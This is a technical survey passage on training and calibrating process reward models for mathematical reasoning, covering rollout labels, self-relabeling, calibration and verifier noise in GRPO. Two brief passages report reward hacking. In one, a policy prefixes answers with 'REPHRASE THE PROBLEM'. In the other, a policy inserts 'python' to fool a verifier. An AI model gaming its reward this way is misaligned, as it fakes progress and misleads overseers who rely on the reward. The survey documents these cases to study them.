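For the valid step in the hard problem, the ideal ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1, which is correct. But with 8 rollouts, a single success gives 0.125/0.1 = 1.25, which the cap reduces to 1. The target is then the same as the any-success label and averages 0.57. On a problem that the model solves half of the time, the target for a valid step with a success probability of 0.5 still averages only 0.86, because the cap lowers estimates that are too high but doesn't raise those that are too low. SCAN reduces this error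 by leaving out problems with a low success rate.

SCAN's ratio also improves on the raw count by adjusting for how often the model solves the problem. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* treats a positive label as less reliable when it rests on fewer successes. It assumes that success probabilities follow a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution, which becomes Beta($a+k$, $b+N-k$) after $k$ successes in $N$ rollouts. This method treats one success in 16 as weak evidence on any problem. But a valid step should get about one success in 16 if the model solves the problem 6% of the time, while the same result strongly suggests an error if the model solves the problem 90% of the time. SCAN's ratio is about 1 in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

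Ding and colleagues trained one PRM on 101,000 solutions labeled by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and another on 197,000 solutions labeled by three models. The first had an average F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench and the second 59.1, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on human labels. Most of the improvement the paper reports, from 19.9 to 59.1, does not come from correcting rollout labels, because 19.9 is the score of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct when prompted to act as a critic.

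A better comparison combined rollouts with consensus filtering by a 32-billion-parameter judge. With 100,000 samples in each case, the PRM scored 52.5 without SCAN's corrections and 60.8 with them. This still doesn't separate the effect of the new targets from that of the choice of problems. SCAN also reportedly lowered the share of noisy samples on ProcessBench from 56.2% to 19.1% with a Llama labeling model and from 51.8% to 29.4% with a Qwen model. But leaving out problems the model seldom solves would reduce that share even if the targets stayed the same.

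The team did vary the target alone, by changing $d$. Setting $d=0$ gives hard labels everywhere, and setting it to the length of the solution gives soft labels everywhere. The best results came from a mixture, $d=2$, rather than from either extreme. The soft labels here are already divided by $s$, whereas other teams compared hard labels with the plain share.

### Comparing success before and after a step

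*GenPRM* compares each step with the one before it instead of with the whole problem. Its relative progress is

$$P_t = \frac{c_t}{c_{t-1}},$$

where $c_0$ is the success rate on the problem. A step gets the label 1 if $P_t$ is at least 0.8, and once a step has no successes, all later steps get 0. The baker's steps have ratios of 0.94, 0.17 and 0, which give the labels 1, 0 and 0.

The valid step in the hard problem has a ratio of 0.1/0.1 = 1 and passes. The wrong step in the easy problem also passes, with a ratio of 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.95. The method can detect a repairable error only if the labeling model often fails to repair it. If the success probability fell from 0.95 to 0.4, the ratio would be 0.42 and the label would be 0, whereas the any-success rule would almost certainly give a label of 1.

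On hard problems, the ratio is very sensitive to chance. *GenPRM* therefore samples more on these problems, using 128 rollouts per step if the success rate is below 10%, 64 for most other problems and 32 if it is at least 90%. Even 128 may be too few. Suppose the success probability is exactly 0.05 before and after a valid step. The step then needs at least 6 successes in 128 rollouts to pass, and it gets fewer 38% of the time. The any-success rule would mislabel the same step about once in 700 labelings.

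Relative progress should therefore help most on easy problems, where the any-success rule accepts too many repaired errors, and could hurt on hard ones. The F1 scores on ProcessBench fit this expectation:

| A step counts as correct if | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rollout succeeds | 72.9 | 78.9 | 73.2 | 68.0 | 73.2 |
| Success falls by at most 0.5 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 72.8 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
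| Ratio is at least 0.5 | 75.7 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 73.5 |
| Ratio is at least 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Ratio is at least 1 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 72.3 |

Nearly three quarters of the gain from the 0.8 threshold came from grade-school problems, and the any-success rule did best on OlympiadBench. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 did worse overall than the any-success rule. A valid step that leaves the success probability unchanged would fail that test about half the time by chance.

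These differences may understate the effect of the labels. *GenPRM* also uses consensus filtering, which removed about 51% of the data, so every remaining label agrees with a judge. If the team filtered each version in the same way, the labeling rule affected only which solutions remained in the training set.

### Choosing the model that measures progress

*Rewarding Progress* accepts that the reward depends on a model and asks which model it should be. It rejects the idea that a step reward should mainly measure correctness, because a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps before it finds the answer. Its reward model, called a process advantage verifier, predicts how much a step changes the success probability of a separate prover. The total reward for a step is

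$$Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu},$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the policy's own success probability after the step, $A^{\mu}$ is the change in the prover's success probability, and $\alpha$ is a weight.

The change in success probability shows whether a step helped, which the level alone does not. Suppose a search has two partial solutions, with success probabilities of 0.55 and 0.2. One candidate step lowers the first to 0.5, and another raises the second to 0.4. If the search can keep only one and chooses by level alone, it keeps the first, although the step made it worse.

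Rewarding the level of a strong prover's success probability, instead of the change in it, caused a more obvious failure in reinforcement learning. The policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which earned a high reward because a strong prover can still solve a problem after it has been restated.

The prover has to differ from the policy because ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers already uses the policy's own changes to calculate its updates. A stronger prover isn't necessarily better, because one that nearly always succeeds gives changes near zero, as does a very weak one.

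For an idealized policy update with a small step size $\gamma$ and exact success probabilities, the derivation in *Rewarding Progress* shows that the policy's average success probability improves by at least an amount proportional to

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(A^{\mu}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}(A^{\mu}A^{\pi})\big].$$

The first term is large if the prover's success probability varies a lot across the steps the policy might write. The second term is positive if the prover and the policy tend to do better after the same steps.

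This is why a weak prover can help a strong policy. Suppose the policy writes a valid step half of the time and a wrong one otherwise. It succeeds 92% of the time after the valid step and 90% after the wrong one, while a weaker prover succeeds 50% and 10% of the time. The expression in brackets is 0.042 with the weaker prover and 0.0002 if the policy serves as its own prover, because the weaker prover's success depends much more on whether the step was valid.

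A prover can also be a policy that gets $K$ attempts and keeps a successful one. Its success probability is $1-(1-p)^K$, the same formula as the mean any-success label. The any-success rule therefore acts like a stronger labeling model that gets $K$ attempts and selects perfectly among them. With four attempts, an increase in $p$ from 0.02 to 0.05 raises the success probability by 0.11, while an increase from 0.7 to 0.9 raises it by only 0.008. In a search with a 2-billion-parameter policy, $K=4$ gave the best results among several values up to 32.

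The experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition problems. The search extended several partial solutions at once and kept the highest-scoring ones after each step. It was over 8% more accurate than Best-of-N with an outcome reward model and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient, but the two methods differed in both the reward and the way solutions were built. A cleaner comparison used the same kind of search but scored steps only by the policy's success probability. Relative to that baseline, adding the prover's progress made the search 8 times as compute-efficient with the 9-billion-parameter policy.

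For the 27-billion-parameter policy, the 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion-parameter one. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for policies of both 2 and 9 billion parameters, although the policies overtook it within a few updates. Training with progress rewards gave over 7% higher accuracy than training with outcome rewards alone, and needed 5 to 6 times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy.

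The team ran 20 rollouts from each of more than 300,000 partial solutions and trained these reward models with cross-entropy, using the share of rollouts that succeeded as a soft target. They then used the models' predictions to calculate the changes in success probability. Any-success labels would have been a poor substitute, since they are 1 for nearly every step with a success probability of 0.4 or 0.5, and the method tries to measure the difference between those two values.

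The progress reward ranks the two test cases correctly, with 0 for the valid step and −0.05 for the repaired error, but the penalty for the error is small. If a weaker prover's success probability fell from 0.5 to 0.02 after the error, the reward would be −0.48. But the same prover might never solve the hard problem, and then every step in it, valid or not, would get 0. One prover is therefore unlikely to suit problems of all difficulties. Ding and colleagues similarly expect labels to be best when the labeling model's ability matches the difficulty of the problem.

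*Rewarding Progress* did not test whether its reward models could find errors. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) provides some evidence on a related target, which favors steps that move a model toward the known answer. A PRM trained on this target averaged an F1 of 34.6 on ProcessBench, against 27.7 for one trained on ordinary rollout labels. Combining the new target with rollouts did better than a process advantage verifier and took less computation. But all the scores it reports for either target alone are far below those of PRMs trained on human labels.

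### Discarding successes that repaired the step

Xie and colleagues target step correctness and try to remove the effect of repairs directly. They use a language model to check whether each successful rollout corrected the step being labeled. If the rollout did, they count it as a failure for that step.

Without the one rollout that redid the subtraction, the baker's second step has no successes and gets the label 0. If the judge recognized every repair, the wrong step's share in the easy problem would also fall from 0.9 to 0, which none of the ratios could achieve.

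The any-success rule makes this correction fragile, because a single missed repair restores the label of 1. If the judge misses 10% of repairs, each rollout from the wrong step still counts as a success with probability 0.09. With 8 rollouts, the step would then be labeled 1 53% of the time, while its soft target would average only 0.09. Soft targets may therefore suit this kind of cleaning better, although Xie and colleagues used hard ones.

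In the team's audit of seven labeling models, labels corrected by a 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with human labels 66.7% to 69.3% of the time, compared with 61.0% to 66.5% for uncorrected labels. A 14-billion-parameter judge raised the best result to 71.0%. The method can only change a label from 1 to 0, so a valid step from which all 8 rollouts fail keeps its wrong label of 0.

Besides looking for repairs, the judge is prompted to assess whether the current step is "actually correct", and it can use its own knowledge of mathematics to do so. The improvement therefore comes partly from adding a judge to the rollouts. But the judge alone was not very good at finding errors. In tests by Ding and colleagues, the same model averaged 36.8 on ProcessBench when prompted as a critic. The PRM trained on the corrected labels did better than both this judge and the PRM trained on any-success labels.

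To deal with the remaining errors, Xie and colleagues used the PRM to revise its own training labels, replacing those that differed from its score by more than 0.3, then 0.2 and then 0.1. The table shows where the overall improvement came from, with SCAN and human labels for comparison. All the PRMs have 7 billion parameters and started from Qwen2.5-Math models. The last four columns give accuracy in percent.

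| Training labels | Average F1 | GSM8K, flawed | GSM8K, flawless | OlympiadBench, flawed | OlympiadBench, flawless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-success rule | 30.4 | 33.2 | 92.7 | 12.6 | 60.1 |
| Repairs discarded | 44.3 | 55.6 | 94.5 | 22.5 | 61.2 |
| Repairs discarded, then relabeled | 57.4 | 65.5 | 95.1 | 35.8 | 60.5 |
| SCAN, larger dataset | 59.1 | 72.9 | 90.7 | 44.2 | 47.8 |
| Human labels | 56.5 | 53.1 | 95.3 | 35.7 | 87.3 |

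(The F1 scores in the first three rows don't quite match the accuracies Xie and colleagues report. Calculated from those accuracies, the averages would be 31.1, 47.0 and 57.7.)

Both stages made the PRM much better at finding errors, but neither increased the share of flawless OlympiadBench solutions it accepted. SCAN's PRM accepted even fewer. The corrected PRMs match the one trained on human labels in average F1 because they find more errors in grade-school problems, but they still reject far more valid work on hard problems. This suggests that the corrections work much better for wrong steps that the labeling model repairs than for valid steps from which it fails to reach the correct answer. In SCAN's case, the cause may be that the training data left out the problems on which valid steps have low success probabilities, so the PRM could not learn to give such steps high scores.

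Newer judges that were not trained on step labels find errors better than any of these PRMs. Two such judges in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) averaged F1 scores of 69.6 and 76.4 on ProcessBench. On OlympiadBench they scored 65.5 and 71.9, compared with 45.9 for SCAN and 44.1 for the relabeled PRM. Correcting rollout labels is therefore no longer the obvious way to build an error detector, at least when a strong judge is available and affordable.

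### When a reward model relabels its own data

Letting a PRM change its own training labels risks confirming its mistakes. Xie and colleagues argue that few labels are wrong once the repairs are removed, so when the model strongly disagrees with a label, the label is probably wrong. But their own audit found that about 3 in 10 of the corrected labels disagreed with human labels, which is a lot of noise for an argument that assumes few labels are wrong.

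Suppose a group contains steps that the PRM cannot distinguish, with 80% labeled 1 and 20% labeled 0. An ideally trained PRM scores them all at 0.8. In the first round, the labels of 1 stay at 1 because they differ from the score by only 0.2, while the labels of 0 become 0.8. This raises the average label to 0.96, and after the third round it is 0.992. If only 20% of the labels had been 1, the average after the third round would be 0.008. A group with 60% positive labels would keep an average of 0.6, because every label differs from the score by more than 0.3 and becomes 0.6.

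Relabeling therefore turns a clear majority into near certainty. This helps if the minority labels are random errors, but it reinforces the error if the majority is wrong. Suppose the group consists of valid steps in hard problems, and for 80% of them, all 8 of the labeling model's rollouts failed. Before relabeling, the 20% with a label of 1 still raise the PRM's scores for the group. Afterward, their labels are also close to 0, so almost nothing in the training data counters the PRM's low scores.

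A real PRM can do better than this calculation suggests, because it starts from a language model that already has some mathematical ability. It may classify a valid calculation step correctly even if most similar steps in the training data are mislabeled. The confidence loss in weak-to-strong training relies on the same possibility.

Relabeling had mixed effects on a smaller PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. On GSM8K, it raised the model's accuracy on flawed solutions from 39.5% to 51.4% and on flawless ones from 76.2% to 77.3%. On OlympiadBench, it lowered accuracy on flawed solutions from 17.1% to 16.5% and on flawless ones from 57.6% to 54.8%. We would expect this pattern if relabeling helps where the model is already fairly reliable and reinforces its errors where it is not. The evidence is weak, because the decreases are small and both accuracies rose on Omni-MATH, which is also hard.

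*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses a more cautious form of self-labeling as a baseline. The PRM labels an unlabeled step 1 if it scores the step at 0.9 or higher and 0 if it scores the step at 0.1 or lower, and it leaves other steps unlabeled. It also keeps training on solutions that came with step labels, and it never overwrites those labels. These thresholds alone wouldn't prevent confident mistakes, but the fixed labels can correct some of them.

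Xie and colleagues could test for self-confirmation by running the relabeling procedure on the human-labeled steps from their audit and counting how often a changed label moved toward the human label and how often it moved away. If the changes were mostly right on easy problems and mostly wrong on problems the labeling model rarely solves, the procedure would be hiding the labeling model's weaknesses instead of correcting them.

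## Calibration and the uses of scores that need it

Changing the target can change what a score of 0.8 means, even if the reward model still ranks the same solutions first. This doesn't matter in Best-of-N, which uses only the order of the candidates. But a program that stops sampling once it has probably found the answer, or that declines to answer a question it will probably get wrong, depends on the score's actual value.

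### Calibrated to which event?

Scores are calibrated to an event if the event happens in about 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8, in about 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3, and so on. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the scores $r_i$ and the outcomes $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-y_i)^2.$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scores into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8. It takes the gap between the average score $\bar r_b$ and the average outcome $\bar y_b$ in each bin, and weights it by the number of cases $n_b$:

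$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar r_b-\bar y_b\big|.$$

Park and colleagues note that a model can get an ECE of zero by giving every case the overall average, although identical scores don't distinguish one case from another. The Brier score penalizes this, but even a model with perfect probabilities usually scores above zero because the outcomes are partly random. If the outcome is a single success or failure, a perfect model's Brier score can be as high as 0.25. If the outcome is the share of 8 rollouts that succeeded, a perfect model's score is at most about 0.03. Brier scores from studies with different numbers of rollouts are therefore hard to compare.

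Both formulas leave open what $y$ records. Suppose 80% of the steps in a group of look-alikes are valid. The labeling model succeeds from 50% of the valid steps and 5% of the wrong ones. A weaker policy, the one people will actually use, succeeds from 20% and 1%. Each event then calls for a different score:

| Event | Calibrated score |
|---|---|
| The step is correct | 0.80 |
| The labeling model succeeds from here | 0.41 |
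| The weaker policy succeeds from here | 0.16 |
| At least one of 8 rollouts by the labeling model succeeds | 0.86 |

A reward model that scores these steps at 0.80 has an ECE of zero measured against step correctness, 0.39 against the labeling model's success and 0.64 against the weaker policy's success. The any-success score is close to the share of valid steps here only by coincidence. In a harder problem, where the labeling model succeeds from 5% of the valid steps and 0.5% of the wrong ones, that score would be 0.28.

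### Sampling budgets

The clearest use for a calibrated success probability is deciding how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. To have at least one success with probability $C$, one therefore needs

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. With $C=0.95$ and $p=0.3$, this gives 8.4, so 9 samples. But a PRM trained on any-success labels from 8 rollouts would score the same step at about 0.94, and the formula would then call for only 2 samples. Two samples from this step include a success 51% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to other steps.

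| Success probability | Samples needed | Any-success score | Samples based on that score | Actual chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 149 | 0.149 | 19 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.570 | 4 | 34% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.942 | 2 | 51% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.9999 | 1 | 70% |

The mistake is in the units. An any-success score refers to a whole batch of 8 rollouts, so the formula counts batches. A score of 0.94 calls for 1.06 batches, or 8.5 samples, which again rounds up to 9. Anyone who knows how many rollouts went into each label can make this conversion. The crowding of any-success scores near 1 is also a smaller problem for budgets than it might appear, because good steps need few samples anyway. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 translate into 6 and 4 samples.

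The formula guarantees only that the pool contains a right answer. Someone or something still has to pick it out, which requires good ranking.

Even perfectly calibrated scores can give sampling budgets that are too small. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish between two equally common kinds of problem, one with a success probability of 0.05 and the other with 0.55. The calibrated score for both is 0.3, which implies that 9 samples are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. But 9 samples contain a success 37% of the time for the first kind and 99.9% for the second, an average of 68%. Using 0.05 for both would raise the average to nearly 98% but require 59 samples per problem. Park and colleagues' quantile loss makes this tradeoff by training the model to predict a value that the true success probability will exceed in, say, 90% of cases.

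### Recalibrating published reward models

Park and colleagues first measured how far the scores of published PRMs were from the success probabilities of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The language models attempted 500 competition problems from MATH and 60 harder ones from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. Park and colleagues estimated each partial solution's success probability from 8 rollouts. The table shows some of the Brier scores for their main PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

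| Problems | Policy | Accuracy of a single attempt | Brier score, original | Brier score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.241 | 0.069 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| AIME | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| AIME | R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 0.414 | 0.069 |

Most of the error was overestimation. When the team counted only scores that were too high, the error in the last row fell just slightly, from 0.414 to 0.402. They report that overestimation was worst for weak policies and hard problems. The weakest policy did have the largest error on MATH, but it had the smallest on AIME, where R1-Qwen-7B, the most accurate of the six, had the largest. Perhaps the weakest policy made such obvious mistakes on the AIME problems that the PRM gave its solutions low scores.

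This is only partly a failure of the PRM, because the test used a different event from the one the PRM was trained to predict. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on hard labels after consensus filtering, so it learned mostly to judge whether steps are correct. A valid step in an AIME problem should score close to 1, even if a small policy will almost certainly fail to finish the solution. The budgets based on the original scores fit this explanation. For Best-of-N, the program sets the budget before the policy has written anything, and with the original scores it allowed about one sample per MATH problem for all six policies. A model of step correctness would not be expected to give a bare question a low score, since nothing in it is wrong yet.

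Park and colleagues found that standard recalibration methods often helped with weak policies on MATH, where nearly all scores were too high, but typically failed on AIME. Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same number, isotonic regression fits a rising step function from old scores to new ones, and histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. All three give the same new score to any two steps with the same old score. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to an 80% chance of success on MATH and a 10% chance on AIME, no such mapping can be right for both datasets.

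Their own method fine-tunes the PRM for each policy, using rollouts on 500 other MATH problems, so the correction can depend on the question and the position of the step. The PRM outputs three numbers, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. For a quantile $\beta$ and a success share $s$, the loss is

$$\beta\max(0,\,s-r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,\,r-s).$$

At $\beta=0.1$, an estimate that is too high costs nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount.

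Recalibration reduced the Brier score for every policy on both sets of problems. The Brier score of 0.003 for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is nearly perfect, but always predicting 0 would do about as well because that policy almost never succeeds.

The team set budgets using the 10% quantile, a target of $C=0.99$ and a maximum of 64 samples. With all 64 samples, Llama-3.2-1B solved 47.6% of the MATH problems. With recalibrated budgets, it solved 46.2% using 64% of the samples, while budgets based on the original scores were so small that accuracy dropped to 22.8%. Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.4% with all 64 samples and 83.7% with 23% of them. On AIME, the recalibrated budgets stayed above 90% of the maximum, because any estimate below 0.07 requires all 64 samples.

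A PRM's calibration was largely separate from its ability to rank solutions. Another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, was fairly well calibrated before recalibration, but choosing among 64 solutions by its scores lowered R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH from 75.6% for a single attempt to 62.8%. The Qwen PRM was poorly calibrated, but choosing by its scores raised accuracy to 86.4%. Park and colleagues therefore used the recalibrated scores to set budgets and the original scores to rank solutions.

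### Predicting how reliable a score is

Li and colleagues address the case where one score covers steps with very different success probabilities. Their reward model, BetaPRM, outputs a mean $\mu$, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration $\kappa$, which is high if the model expects the success probability to be close to $\mu$. Together they define a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha=\mu\kappa$ and $\beta=(1-\mu)\kappa$. The probability of $S$ successes in $K$ rollouts is then

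$$\Pr(S)=\binom{K}{S}\frac{B(S+\alpha,\,K-S+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, and training maximizes this probability.

For a score of 0.5 and 16 rollouts, a very high concentration gives a predicted chance of about 20% for exactly 8 successes and 1 in 65,536 for 16. With a concentration of $\kappa=2$, all 17 possible counts are equally likely, at about 6% each. A high concentration therefore fits best when the counts for a certain kind of step are near 8, and a low one fits best when they are a mixture of 0s and 16s. Cross-entropy on the share of successes trains the model to output 0.5 in both cases. The method needs several rollouts per step, because with only one, the probability of success is $\mu$ whatever the concentration.

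Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM and a standard PRM from four different base models on the same visual reasoning data, with 16 rollouts per step. In Best-of-16 on four benchmarks, BetaPRM's average accuracy was 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points higher. Selection with the standard PRM took the solution with the highest average score, while selection with BetaPRM subtracted a penalty for each step with a high predicted uncertainty. The gains therefore combine the effects of better predicted means and of using the uncertainty.

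On human-labeled step errors, the two did about equally well, with differences between −0.6 and +1.2 points in overall F1. This makes sense, because even a reliable estimate of the success probability doesn't directly measure whether a step is correct.

The team also used the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling. Their program samples a few solutions and calculates upper and lower bounds for each one's score. It stops if the leading solution's lower bound is above every other solution's upper bound. Otherwise it takes the most promising alternative, cuts it off at a step that looks weak or uncertain, and samples new endings from there. With two of the base models, this used 16.76% to 33.57% fewer tokens than generating all 16 solutions and slightly raised accuracy on every benchmark. Without early stopping, the method saved fewer tokens and was usually a little less accurate than generating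 all 16, perhaps because the extra candidates created more chances for error by an imperfect PRM.

When the program instead used a standard PRM, with $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$ as a rough measure of uncertainty, it was less accurate on every benchmark and used more tokens in all but one case. This is better evidence for the learned concentration than the Best-of-16 results, because both versions used the same rule.

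### When the labeling model is not the deployed policy

BetaPRM's concentration reflects uncertainty about the labeling model's success. If people then use the PRM with a weaker policy, it can be confidently wrong. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. Let $p_1$ be the labeling model's success probability after a step and $p_2$ the deployed policy's. The error of a score $r$ is then

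$$r-p_2=(r-p_1)+(p_1-p_2).$$

The first part is the reward model's own error, and the second comes from the mismatch between the labeling model and the deployed policy. For example, if the score is 0.9, the labeling model succeeds 80% of the time, and the deployed policy succeeds 30% of the time, the total error is 0.6, with 0.1 from the reward model and 0.5 from the mismatch. More labels from the same labeling model can reduce the 0.1 but not the 0.5.

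To show the first part, Qiao and colleagues compared a PRM's scores with the share of correct rollouts from the models that labeled its training data. The errors were centered on zero for a familiar type of problem but were much larger for a type of geometry problem left out of training. To show the second part, they estimated success probabilities with a weak policy of 2 billion parameters, and the PRM's scores were too high on average. On familiar problems, this is good evidence of a mismatch between the weak policy and the labeling models. The overestimation was greater on MathVision, an unfamiliar benchmark, but the PRM's own error may have contributed there, and the test doesn't separate the two causes.

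The BayesianPRM method attaches 20 small scoring networks to one language model and combines their scores in two stages. First, another network, trained on held-out steps, gives more weight to the scores it predicts will be reliable for the current step. The second stage multiplies each weight by $e^{-r_m/0.05}$, where $r_m$ is the score from network $m$, which gives lower scores more influence. If two networks with equal weights give 0.6 and 0.8, the lower score's weight becomes about 55 times the other's, and the final score is 0.604.

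The second stage is meant to correct for the mismatch, but it uses no information about the deployed policy. It lowers a score only to the extent that the 20 networks disagree. If all 20 give 0.8 but the deployed policy succeeds 30% of the time, the score stays at 0.8.

The first two rows below show average results on four visual reasoning benchmarks, with InternVL3-8B as the policy and all training labels from older models in the same family. In the last two rows, 20% of the data had labels from the deployed policy.

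| Method | Rollouts from the deployed policy? | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | No | 0.209 | 0.257 |
| BayesianPRM | No | 0.173 | 0.186 |
| Quantile regression | Yes | 0.167 | 0.187 |
| BayesianPRM | Yes | 0.123 | 0.126 |

BayesianPRM reduced the Brier score by 0.036 compared with the standard PRM, and adding labels from the deployed policy reduced it by another 0.050. Without those labels, BayesianPRM was about as well calibrated as quantile regression was with them. But most of its remaining error was overestimation, which suggests that a general shift toward lower scores can't replace rollouts from the deployed policy. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning had Brier scores between 0.237 and 0.279, even though they also used the deployed policy's labels.

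In the same tests, BetaPRM was slightly worse calibrated than the standard PRM, with a Brier score of 0.225, possibly because its loss, unlike cross-entropy, doesn't guarantee that the predicted mean matches the average share when the true distribution isn't a Beta distribution. It still chose slightly better answers in Best-of-16, with 55.7% accuracy against the standard PRM's 55.0%, and BayesianPRM reached 56.5%. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, which was mostly 0.5 to 1.5 points on a single benchmark.

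### How verifier errors change the reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes to earn more reward, so it also learns from the reward's errors. Suppose a verifier gives correct solutions a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, but rejects correct solutions with probability $a$ and accepts wrong ones with probability $b$. By the flip-rate formula for noisy labels, a policy that is correct with probability $p$ then earns an average reward of

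$$b+(1-a-b)\,p.$$

False positives add a constant $b$ to the expected reward, which doesn't affect which policy is best. But a gain in accuracy raises the reward by only $J=1-a-b$ times as much as it would without label noise. Training should still improve the policy if $J$ is positive, make no progress if it is zero, and make the policy worse if it is negative.

Most of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several solutions to a problem and turns each reward $r_i$ into

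$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that subtracting the mean removes the constant $b$ but not the factor $J$. For example, suppose half of the solutions are correct, $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$. The average gap in $A$ between correct and wrong solutions is then 0.6/0.49, or about 1.22, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. They also prove that with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains.

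*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small study of grade-school problems, disagrees in part. It argues that random flips only rescale and shift the expected reward, and that GRPO's normalization cancels both effects. But the normalization works on individual rewards, which remain 0 or 1 after a flip. If half of the solutions are correct and 10% of verdicts flip at random, the standard deviation is 0.5 with or without the flips, so the gap between the average normalized rewards of correct and incorrect solutions still shrinks from 2 to 1.6. A better explanation for why the flips did little harm in that study is that the optimizer adjusts its updates for the size of recent gradients.

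*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. Policies often tolerated a lot of random noise. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final accuracy on MATH problems only from 75.9% to 72.0%. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. In code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues, a policy reached 20.8% without noise; at $J=0.3$, it reached 16.0% with mostly false negatives and 14.6% with mostly false positives.

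GRPO's normalization may explain part of that difference. Suppose 20% of the solutions are correct. With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$, the normalized reward gap between correct and wrong solutions is 0.82. Swapping the two rates leaves $J$ at 0.3, but the gap falls to 0.63 because more wrong solutions earn a reward, which raises the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

All of these formulas assume that errors don't depend on how the policy writes its solution. When errors do depend on this, a low error rate gives little protection. In experiments also included in the review, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% as the policy learned to include the word. A verifier's error rate can also change as the policy improves. In tests without reinforcement learning, one model-based verifier rejected 68% of the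 wrong solutions from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### Graded or binary rewards?

The following comparisons vary the reward, not the labels used to train a reward model. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses the simplest way to get both binary and probabilistic rewards from one judge. The judge answers 1 or 0, and the reward is either that answer or the probability the judge assigned to 1. As with training labels, drawing the answer at random from the judge's probabilities adds noise without changing the average reward, while taking the more likely answer changes the average.

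GRPO doesn't require calibrated scores, because adding a constant to all rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the normalized rewards. The relative spacing of the scores does matter. For three partial solutions with success probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, soft scores give normalized rewards of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Any-success scores from 8 rollouts give −1.41, 0.70 and 0.72, so training barely favors the best solution over the middle one.

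Graded rewards have their clearest advantage when every solution in a group fails. All binary rewards are then 0, and the policy learns nothing from the group. With 8 solutions and a success probability of 0.02, this happens 85% of the time. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compared the two kinds of reward when training a model to write code with machine-checked proofs. The graded reward depended on how many proof obligations a program met, and the binary reward was 1 only if the whole program passed. On code generation, the graded reward led to a 93.5% success rate and the binary reward to 71.0%. On repairing existing proofs, the rates were 76.7% and 75.2%. In this test, a verifier checked each obligation, so partial credit reflected real progress.

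A learned reward model's scores are noisy, and GRPO can magnify the noise. If all 8 solutions in a group are wrong and a process reward model (PRM) scores four at 0.02 and four at 0.04, the normalized rewards are −1 and 1, the same as if four solutions had been right and four wrong. A binary verifier would score all eight the same, so their normalized rewards would be 0. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Agrawal and colleagues in which a model trained with a PRM as its reward dropped from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K. Using the PRM only for groups in which every solution failed avoided this collapse. Under that restriction, the PRM could still rank one wrong solution above another, but it could not rank a wrong solution above a right one.

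*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) follows a similar principle. It groups solutions by a binary verifier's verdict, then uses a reward model's scores to make finer distinctions within each group. The paper reports that this consistently worked better than either signal alone on mathematical reasoning.

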